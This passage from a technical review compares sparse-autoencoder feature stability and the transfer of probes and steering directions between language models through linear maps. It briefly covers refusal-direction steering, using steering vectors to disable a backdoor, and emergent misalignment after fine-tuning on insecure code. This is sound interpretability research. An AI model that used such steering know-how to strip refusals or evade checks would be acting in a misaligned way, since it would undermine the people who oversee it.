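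They used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one matching of features with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama-3-8B, shared only 30%.

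Many of the features with no close counterpart in the other SAE were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the representation space rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

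A feature carried between models may therefore be one of several equally good descriptions. Suppose two SAEs on model A reconstruct its representations equally well but share only 42% of their features. If the maps P and Q are accurate, both SAEs will also work about equally well when carried to model B, so the maps give no reason to prefer one set of features over the other. A successful transfer shows that a feature is a usable description of B's representations, but an SAE trained on B from a random start might never find it.

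Further training on B doesn't show whether the transferred features are the only good solution. Chen and colleagues found that features moved less during training from the transferred start than from a random one, and took this as a sign that the transfer had put them near their final positions. But if the outcome depends on the starting point, training will often end near the transferred features even if other solutions are just as good. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Its SAEs all started from the same seed, which may explain some of the agreement between them.

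Comparisons between models need a comparison within one model as a benchmark. If two SAEs on the same model share only 30% of their features, then 30% is the most one could hope for between SAEs on different models.

### Making features reproducible

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers can make SAE features much more consistent and should routinely measure consistency. In their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, matched features from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.80. Features active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million averaged 0.51, while the most frequent averaged 0.96. Matched features with high similarity also had similar descriptions.

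The average of 0.80 doesn't directly contradict the 42%, because the first is a mean similarity and the second is the share of features above a strict threshold. Song and colleagues also used SAEs half as wide and chose the training settings that made them most consistent. Their result shows that careful choices can make SAEs fairly consistent, but it doesn't show that SAEs usually are.

Simulations with known features show why dictionary size matters. When the dictionary size matched the true number of features, TopK SAEs had a similarity of about 0.97 to the true features. With twice as many features as needed, this similarity was still 0.95, but agreement between seeds was lower (0.77) because several learned features could stand for the same true one. With a tenth of the features needed, similarity to the true features was 0.75 and agreement between seeds was 0.60.

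In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to study the features that don't reappear across runs. They checked how often each feature had a counterpart with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Removing the unstable features had little effect on the reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

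The unstable features changed from run to run but spanned similar subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a simulation with 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The theory predicts this because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the 20 features violate the spark condition and many different sets of directions describe the plane equally well. A linear map can then carry the plane to another model, but not a particular set of directions within it.

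More training data helps only up to a point. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% with five million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference SAE's with five million tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

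The type of SAE also matters, but the findings differ on which type is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, but Song and colleagues found the opposite. This may be because many features in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs were hardly ever active, which lowered the average stability of those SAEs. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, the ReLU SAEs were more stable but reconstructed their inputs less accurately.

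Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they assume that every representation is an exact sparse combination of a fixed set of "atomic" features, and prove that even an SAE that is too small should recover the most common ones if it has the right sparsity and the data are varied enough. In their tests on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in 4,000-feature SAEs had matches in all five larger SAEs, which had up to 131,000 features. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component directions. These results are hard to explain if SAE features are arbitrary, but a large share of features had no match.

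Common features that reappear across seeds and dictionary sizes are therefore the best candidates for transfer. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from such features pooled from several runs. After brief further training, these SAEs reconstructed the representations almost as well as ordinary ones. One can test whether a carried feature is also a natural unit in the second model by training several SAEs there from random starts and checking how often the feature reappears. Rare features will often fail this test, even though a researcher may want to monitor a rare behaviour. It is safer to treat the carried direction of a rare feature as a probe or steering direction and test it directly in the second model.

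## Carrying probes and steering directions between models

A linear map between two models transforms probes and steering directions differently, even though both are vectors of the same width. Suppose the embeddings of two models satisfy f′ = Af for an invertible matrix A, as the last-layer theorem guarantees under its conditions. Steering the first model adds a vector v to f. Since A(f + v) = Af + Av, the matching change in the second model is to add Av. A probe w computes the score w·f. To give the same scores in the second model, a probe w′ must satisfy w′·(Af) = w·f for every f, which gives w′ = A⁻ᵀw.

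In the earlier worked example, A = [ 0.5, 0 ; −0.5, 1 ], and one input has the embedding (1, 2) in model 1 and (0.5, 1.5) in model 2. The probe (0, 1) gives this input a score of 2 in model 1. A⁻ᵀ turns the probe into (1, 1), which gives 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 in model 2. The rule for steering directions would leave the probe at (0, 1), which gives 1.5. Using the wrong rule can also reverse the order of two inputs. A second input has the embedding (4, 3) in model 1 and (2, 1) in model 2. The probe gives it a score of 3 in model 1, above the first input's 2, but the wrongly carried probe gives it a score of 1 in model 2, below the first input's 1.5.

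Steering fails in the same way if we use the rule for probes. Adding (1, 0) to an embedding in model 1 raises the second label's logit by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. Adding A(1, 0) = (0.5, −0.5) has the same effect in model 2. The probe rule instead gives (2, 0), and adding that raises the second label's logit by 4 and the third's by 2.

The two rules agree for every vector only if A is a rotation or reflection. If the models have different widths, A has no inverse, so one fits a second map in the other direction, h_A ≈ Nh_B + c. Substituting this into the probe's score gives

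w·h_A ≈ (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c.

The carried probe is Nᵀw, and the constant w·c shifts its threshold.

### Mean differences and discriminants

Many interpretability tools are the difference δ between the average representations of two classes of text. If A maps every representation, it also maps the averages, so the second model's own mean difference is Aδ. If a researcher uses δ as a probe, the rule for steering directions therefore gives the probe they would have built in the second model from the same texts, but its scores differ from the original probe's.

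A Fisher discriminant follows the other rule. It is Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes, so it gives less weight to directions along which texts of the same class vary a lot. The covariance matrix in the second model is AΣAᵀ, and the discriminant there is

(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹Aδ = A⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

Sadeghi and Becker studied the directions between these two in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They computed (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ for many values of λ, which is close to the discriminant direction when λ is small and to the mean difference when λ is large. To compare the directions fairly, they measured each one's steering effect at the strength that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by a fixed amount.

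For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes separated the classes with an area under the ROC curve of 0.96–0.98, against 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. The best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe steered only 21–64% as strongly as the mean difference. A probe that separates the classes well may therefore steer poorly, even in its original model.

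They then fitted maps between the three models on 12,800 Wikipedia texts and used them to carry probes and mean differences from one model to another, with a different rule for each. Carried probes kept 81–91% of the advantage over chance of the target model's own probes. Carried mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect of the target model's own mean differences, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 comparisons.

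Sadeghi and Becker conclude that the models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed. The evidence is suggestive but not strong. The probes were close to the maximum score, which makes losses look small. On a scale without that ceiling, they kept 65–79% of their performance, more than the steering directions kept in 9 of 12 comparisons. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts worse than neutral text (an R-squared of 0.13–0.47 against 0.48–0.70), so part of the loss in steering may come from the maps. Nine of the comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria they had fixed in advance.

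*VERS* (2026) reports the opposite pattern within the Qwen3 family. A steering direction from a 1.7-billion-parameter model shortened the reasoning of every larger model tested, up to 235 billion parameters. A tool that describes activations in words worked only partly on the larger models, where it could rebuild 33–39% of the variance in activations through the maps, compared with 63% in the original model. But this tool needs the map to preserve most of the representation, whereas a probe or steering direction needs it to preserve only one direction. The researchers also tuned the steering strength separately for each model.

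### Three tools and 110 pairs of models

The largest test so far is *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, in which Armstrong and colleagues carried three tools between 11 instruction-tuned models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, from five families. They fitted ridge regression maps on unlabelled prompts and built the carried tools without using the target model's labels.

The first tool was a refusal direction, the difference between the average representations of 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The researchers added it to the target model while it answered 64 new harmless prompts, and counted how often it refused. The second was a correctness direction, computed from 50 questions by subtracting the average representation of the wrong answers from that of the right one. The researchers tested it by using it to pick the highest-scoring candidate answers on ARC and on TruthfulQA,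 a set of questions about common misconceptions. The third was a probe that sorts film reviews into positive and negative.

They measured success by recovery:

recovery = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_own − E₀),

where E_carried is the result with the carried tool, E_own is the result with the target's own tool, and E₀ is the result with neither. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, answers 34% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly by itself and 78% with its own correctness direction. A carried direction that reached 56% would have a recovery of 50%.

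The general map used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains. Other maps also used unlabelled prompts like those the tool works on: harmful and harmless instructions, questions with candidate answers, or reviews. The table shows average recovery in percent, except in the last column, which shows the sentiment probe's accuracy. The target's own probes averaged 89.5% accuracy.

| Data used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
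|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 54 | 16 | 77 | 81.7 |
| General, plus prompts like the tool's | 102 | 88 | 98 | 89.6 |
| General, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88 | 73 | 82 | 88.6 |
| Mathematics questions only (GSM8K) | 2 | −66 | 15 | 57.5 |
| Control: random source direction, general map | 0 | −149 | −3 | 47.5 |
| Control: random direction in the target | 1 | −150 | −6 | 52.2 |

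The large negative values on ARC arise because choosing answers with a random direction is roughly guessing, and the models by themselves do much better.

For refusal, adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the map was enough to raise recovery to 102%. With these prompts included, model size hardly mattered. A direction from Llama-3.2-1B steered the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 at 101% of the strength of its own direction, and the reverse transfer reached 96%. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B was asked to name three jobs in computer programming. It declined when steered with its own refusal direction. It answered as usual when steered with a direction from Qwen2.5-7B carried through the general map, but gave the same refusal once the extra prompts were added to the map.

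### The coverage score

The differences between the maps depend on coverage, which is how much the fitting data vary along the direction to be carried. Armstrong and colleagues quantify this by calculating how ridge regression changes a direction.

Let x be the source's representation of a prompt and y the target's. Suppose that y = Ax + b plus random noise, where A need not be invertible. Let C be the sum of (x − x̄)(x − x̄)ᵀ over the fitting prompts, where x̄ is their average. Ridge regression with penalty λ then gives, on average over the noise, the map

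M = AS, with S = C(C + λI)⁻¹.

The target's own mean difference is Aδ, but the carried one is ASδ. S acts separately along each principal direction of the fitting data. If the squared variation along such a direction adds up to s, S multiplies that part of δ by s/(s + λ). It hardly changes parts of δ along which the data vary a lot, and removes parts along which they never vary. The coverage score is the length that remains:

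c = ‖Sδ‖ / ‖δ‖.

For example, let λ = 1 and δ = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the data have a squared variation of 99 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. The factors are 0.99 and 0.2, so Sδ is (0.594, 0.16) and c is 0.62. If A is a rotation, the carried direction points 38 degrees away from the target's own direction. More prompts might raise the squared variation along the second axis to 9. Then Sδ is (0.594, 0.72), c is 0.93, and the angle falls to less than 3 degrees.

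To bound the angle in general, note that the missing part of δ is (I − S)δ, whose components have the factors λ/(s + λ). The squares of s/(s + λ) and λ/(s + λ) never add up to more than 1, so

‖(I − S)δ‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ · √(1 − c²).

Multiplying by A can stretch this error by at most ‖A‖, the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. The angle θ between the expected carried direction and the expected direction of the target therefore satisfies

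sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), with κ = ‖A‖‖δ‖ / ‖Aδ‖.

κ is 1 if A is a rotation, and larger if A stretches other directions more than it stretches δ. On ARC, the average coverage was 0.83 even with the extra prompts, so the bound is vacuous once κ exceeds 1.8. The proposition explains why more relevant data help, but in practice it rarely guarantees a particular accuracy.

The measured scores follow the expected trend:

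| Data used to fit the map | Coverage, refusal | Recovery, refusal | Coverage, TruthfulQA | Recovery, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K only | 0.46 | 2% | 0.32 | 15% |
| General | 0.88 | 54% | 0.64 | 77% |
| General, plus other datasets | 0.96 | 88% | 0.73 | 82% |
| General, plus prompts like the tool's | 0.995 | 102% | 0.93 | 98% |

Across all maps, pairs and repetitions, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery was 0.45 for sentiment and between 0.67 and 0.71 for the other three tests. But the tests don't share a coverage threshold. Refusal runs with coverage below 0.8 recovered 4% on average, while TruthfulQA recovered 77% at coverage of 0.64.

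The score also cannot show whether two models correspond. It uses the target's activations only to choose λ, and the proposition assumes that the models are linearly related. Consistent with this, coverage did not predict which pairs of models would work well with the general map (a rank correlation of −0.05 for refusal). The researchers also replaced the target's representation with the mapped one on ordinary prompts and measured how much the next-token predictions changed. Choosing the source with the smallest change helped a little, raising recovery for refusal from 54% to 67%.

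The data used to fit the map has to cover the representation that the tool works on, which may differ from the topic of the text. The general data included 600 questions from ARC, but recovery on ARC was only 16%, because the correctness direction compares questions followed by candidate answers and the general data contained only the questions. The maps of Chen and colleagues, fitted on mostly English text, may also have had poor coverage. The smaller Gemma's own direction for Bulgarian worked 31% of the time, while the one carried over from the larger Gemma worked 1% of the time.

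### How much recovery follows from the fitting

Once the map has been fitted on the kind of prompts used to build the tool, much of the 102% recovery follows from how regression works. The recovery is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the two models share a mechanism for refusal.

Suppose some linear function of the source's representation equals 1 for every harmful prompt in the fitting data and 0 for every harmless one. Least squares with a constant term leaves errors that average to zero and are uncorrelated with every linear function of the source's representation, including this one. The errors therefore average to zero within each class, so the map sends each class mean in the source exactly to the corresponding mean in the target, and it sends δ to the target's own mean difference.

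This argument doesn't depend on how the target represents the prompts. The target could assign one arbitrary vector to all harmful prompts and another to all harmless ones, and the carried direction would still match the target's mean difference. The stitches from colour into shape worked for a similar reason. A ridge penalty makes the match approximate. The researchers built the tool and fitted the map on different prompts, but both sets came from the same sources.

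Consistent with this, the carried direction recovered 103% in that comparison, and the target's own direction, computed from the same 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, recovered 97%. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that carrying a refusal direction saves no labelling, since someone still has to choose the prompts by category, but they take its transfer as evidence that the two models' mechanisms correspond. That conclusion is too strong for the maps fitted on harmful and harmless prompts, because those maps could have produced the same result without a shared mechanism.

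Their control with random source directions does not settle the matter either, because it used only the general map. A map fitted mainly on harmful and harmless prompts might turn many source directions partly towards the target's refusal direction, because the target's representations of such prompts vary most along that direction. Carrying random source directions through that map would test this.

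The general map is better evidence of a correspondence, because its data contained no instructions chosen for being harmful. It recovered 54% of the refusal effect on average, ranging from 12% for Qwen2.5-7B to 81% for Gemma-2-2B, while random source directions recovered nothing. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) found something similar with maps fitted on 3,000 ordinary photographs. Emotion directions carried through these maps steered the target models selectively, even between models whose directions were almost unrelated before mapping. The maps did not help between two models whose directions already corresponded.

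The run with other datasets lies between these cases. It used harmful prompts and ordinary instructions from collections not used to build the tool, and recovered 88% for refusal. So the map didn't merely learn the wording of one dataset, but it may have learned where the target puts harmful prompts in general. For correctness, the extra questions came from two other tests. They raised recovery from 16% to 73% on ARC, but only from 77% to 82% on TruthfulQA.

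Carrying is more useful for the correctness and sentiment tools, because unlabelled prompts do not show which answers are right. The researchers compared carried tools with tools built directly in the target from the same prompts. When they had no labels, they used the direction of greatest variance. The first four rows show recovery, and the last two show the difference in accuracy from the target's own probe.

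| Tool and prompts | Carried | Built in the target without labels | Built in the target with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, 16 per class | 103% | 92% | 97% |
| ARC, 10 questions | 44% | −76% | 70% |
| ARC, 200 questions | 88% | −14% | 109% |
| TruthfulQA, 200 questions | 98% | 86% | 101% |
| Sentiment, 10 reviews | −3.6 points | −22.3 points | −12.7 points |
| Sentiment, 256 reviews | +0.8 points | −22.3 points | +1.6 points |

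The source's labels clearly helped. With ten reviews, the carried sentiment probe was better than one built from ten labelled reviews in the target. This could be because the two models represent sentiment in corresponding ways, or because the source in effect labels the new prompts for the target. To distinguish these explanations, one could label the same reviews with the source's probe and build a probe in the target from those labels. If that probe worked as well as the carried one, the linear map would add nothing.

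In earlier work, *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors between models. Some vectors made models refuse harmful prompts, and others disabled a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Oozeer's team trained the maps on each task's own data, in models with up to 3 billion parameters. These results show that the method can be useful, but here too the class means alone might account for part of the effect.

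In *Linear Maps for Cross-Model Finetuning Transfer*, O'Brien, Gajulapalli and Xia (2025) used the fine-tuning task's data to fit a map from a middle layer of a base model to the last layer of its fine-tuned version. They then applied the fine-tuned model's classifier to the map's output. For the text model RoBERTa, this beat a linear probe on the base model on all seven datasets, for example by 83% to 64% on sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types. A linear map followed by a linear classifier is itself a linear classifier on the base model's middle layer. The probe used the base model's last layer, while the map's reported result is for its best layer, so the choice of layer may account for some of the gain.

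### Maps that fail in a new domain

*Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, used linear maps to steer one model with representations from another. Across 20 pairs of models, the average correction rate was about 25% on both TruthfulQA and GSM8K. How well a map fitted was almost uncorrelated with how well it corrected answers (about −0.07), which agrees with Alpman and Altun's finding for probes. For all 20 pairs, maps fitted on verbal questions failed on mathematical ones, and vice versa. The paper concludes that each domain has its own geometry and that a map for one type of reasoning cannot be used for another.

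*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* repeated the test with nine domains. At half the models' depth, a map fitted on one domain had an average R-squared of 0.48 on new prompts from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. A single map fitted on all nine domains reached 0.47, so one linear map can serve them all, and the failures come from extrapolating beyond the fitting data. Even a map fitted on eight domains failed on the ninth, with a score of −0.62.

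A single linear map can fit nine domains even if the relation between the models differs from one domain to another. If mathematical and verbal prompts vary along mostly different directions, one matrix can treat the two sets of directions in unrelated ways. There is some evidence that the domains do use different directions. With 600 prompts from one domain, the average R-squared within that domain was 0.48, but with 600 prompts spread over all nine it was 0.27. If all domains used the same directions, mixing them should have lowered R-squared less. The two papers are therefore compatible, because the domains may well have their own geometry and a linear map can still cover all of them if it is fitted on data from all of them.

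The negative scores also exaggerate how badly directions transfer. R-squared compares the map's predictions with the average representation of the new domain, which was not in the data used to fit the map. A map could predict every difference between prompts correctly and still score far below zero if all its predictions were off by the same constant. Maps fitted on shuffled pairs, which can learn little more than the overall average, scored −1.44, so a wrong average is enough to produce a large negative score. A constant error doesn't affect a carried steering direction, and it shifts a probe's threshold without changing how the probe ranks inputs.

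Steering can fail across domains even when no map between models is involved. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested directions for hierarchical concepts within single models. Directions learned in one domain could often decode the labels in another, but steering with them worked much less well, and almost never worked for some pairs of domains. If a steering direction fails in a new domain in its own model, even a perfect map cannot make it work in that domain in another model.

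The last-layer theorem doesn't apply to the study with nine domains, because the models differ in their vocabularies and predictions. The map for all domains fitted best at a quarter of the models' depth, with an R-squared of 0.62, compared with 0.34 at the last layer. The better fit at earlier layers must have another source, such as the shared input text.

### Random directions that work as well

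Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, obtained less encouraging results. Syed fine-tuned four models (Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Ministral-3-3B and Gemma-2-2B) on code with security flaws. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also behaves badly on unrelated questions. Out of 115 answers, the number that contained code or referred to insecure code without good reason was 4 before fine-tuning and between 43 and 76 afterward.

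The steering direction was the difference between the average last-layer activations of the fine-tuned and original models. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the number of affected answers by 21 to 51. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect in three of the four models, and in the fourth, Gemma, the result depended on the random seed.

Syed then fitted ridge regression maps on the 115 prompts and carried each direction to the other three models. Six of the 12 carried directions reduced the number of affected answers, by 13 to 46. But in all six cases, a random direction of the same length achieved at least half the reduction, and in five of them, a direction orthogonal to the carried one did too. Syed concludes that carried directions influence behaviour without targeting the misalignment.

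This conclusion is fair for these experiments, and the controls suggest a reason. In Qwen, for example, random vectors had almost no effect when they were as long as Qwen's own vector, but a large effect when they were as long as the one carried from Gemma. The carried vector was therefore probably much longer. A long enough push in any direction disrupts a model, and a disrupted model may also write less unwanted code. Scaling all the vectors to have the same length, or the same side effect on neutral text (as Sadeghi and Becker did), would test this explanation.

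Another problem is that 115 prompts are too few to determine a map from Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. The direction is also a difference between two versions of a model on the same prompts, not between two kinds of prompt. If the fitting data come from only one version, they may hardly vary along the change that fine-tuning caused, and coverage would then be low however many prompts were added. Including activations from both versions of each model would raise coverage, but the argument about class means would then apply here too.

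### Information that a model hardly uses

A probe that transfers well may still read information that has little influence on the model's answers. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this with 16 language models and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They trained a linear probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly. When they applied the probe to another model, it predicted that model's correctness with 66% accuracy, compared with 55% with shuffled labels.

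They then removed the probe's subspace from a model's activations and counted how many answers changed. In the first test, 1.5% changed, but there was very little data because only five of the 800 problems had been solved by all 14 models in the main group. In a second test, on problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% changed. Usama and Chang conclude that the models share information about correctness but don't use it much.

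The evidence for sharing is weak. The probe's 66% accuracy is only about three percentage points above the 62.9% it would have achieved by always guessing the more common outcome. The models also have different widths, so a probe for one cannot be applied directly to another, but the paper does not describe a map between them. This makes it unclear what can be concluded about linear maps from the probe's accuracy.

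The small causal effect is easier to accept, but it may not extend to other tools. A probe that predicts whether a model will succeed may mostly detect how hard the problem is. A model doesn't need that information to choose an answer, so removing it should change few answers. The correctness direction of Armstrong and colleagues captures a different property, because it compares candidate answers to the same question. They used it only to score answers, not to steer, so their experiments don't show whether the models use it. Of their three tools, they demonstrated an effect on behaviour only for the refusal direction.

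Usama and Chang also found that similarity scores can be high without any shared learning. Pairs of untrained models had a higher average CKA score (0.864) than pairs of trained ones (0.612). Trained models were also more similar on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), a pattern that held for three of the four problem types but not for mathematics. Neither result concerns directions carried between models, but both are reasons to test the direction itself rather than rely on a high similarity score.

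### Why the studies disagree

Model size is one proposed explanation for the mixed results. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Agarwal (2026) found that carried steering directions worked for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters and less well in smaller ones. But in Armstrong and colleagues' own study, the two smallest target models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, recovered 97% and 102% of the refusal effect. The studies may differ because they used different measures. Recovery is the effect of the carried direction divided by the effect of the target's own direction, so a model that is hard to steer with any direction can still score 100%, even though it would score low on a measure of how often steering works.

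Agarwal's overall result is also hard to interpret. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports success rates of 71.0% with carried directions, 68.0% with the target model's own directions, and 65.7% at baseline. These rates cover 20 ordered pairs of five models, each at its best steering strength. The advantage of the carried directions was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Because even the target models' own directions barely beat the baseline, there was little effect to carry, and the experiment cannot show much about the maps.

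The kind of behaviour probably matters more than size. Armstrong and colleagues tested whether a direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. Random disruption rarely produces a fluent refusal, so few directions other than the right one would succeed. Syed tested whether a direction could stop a model from writing unwanted code, which many other disturbances can also do. The same carried direction could therefore look specific in the first kind of test but not in the second.

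The two studies also differ in how many prompts they used for their maps. Syed used 115, while Armstrong and colleagues used 5,400 before adding any for the tool. Armstrong and colleagues also scaled every direction to the same length before steering, so a carried vector could not gain an advantage by being longer. These differences are enough to explain the conflicting results without assuming that refusal is shared between models and emergent misalignment is not. Carrying both directions between the same models, with the same maps and controls, could show whether the behaviours themselves differ.
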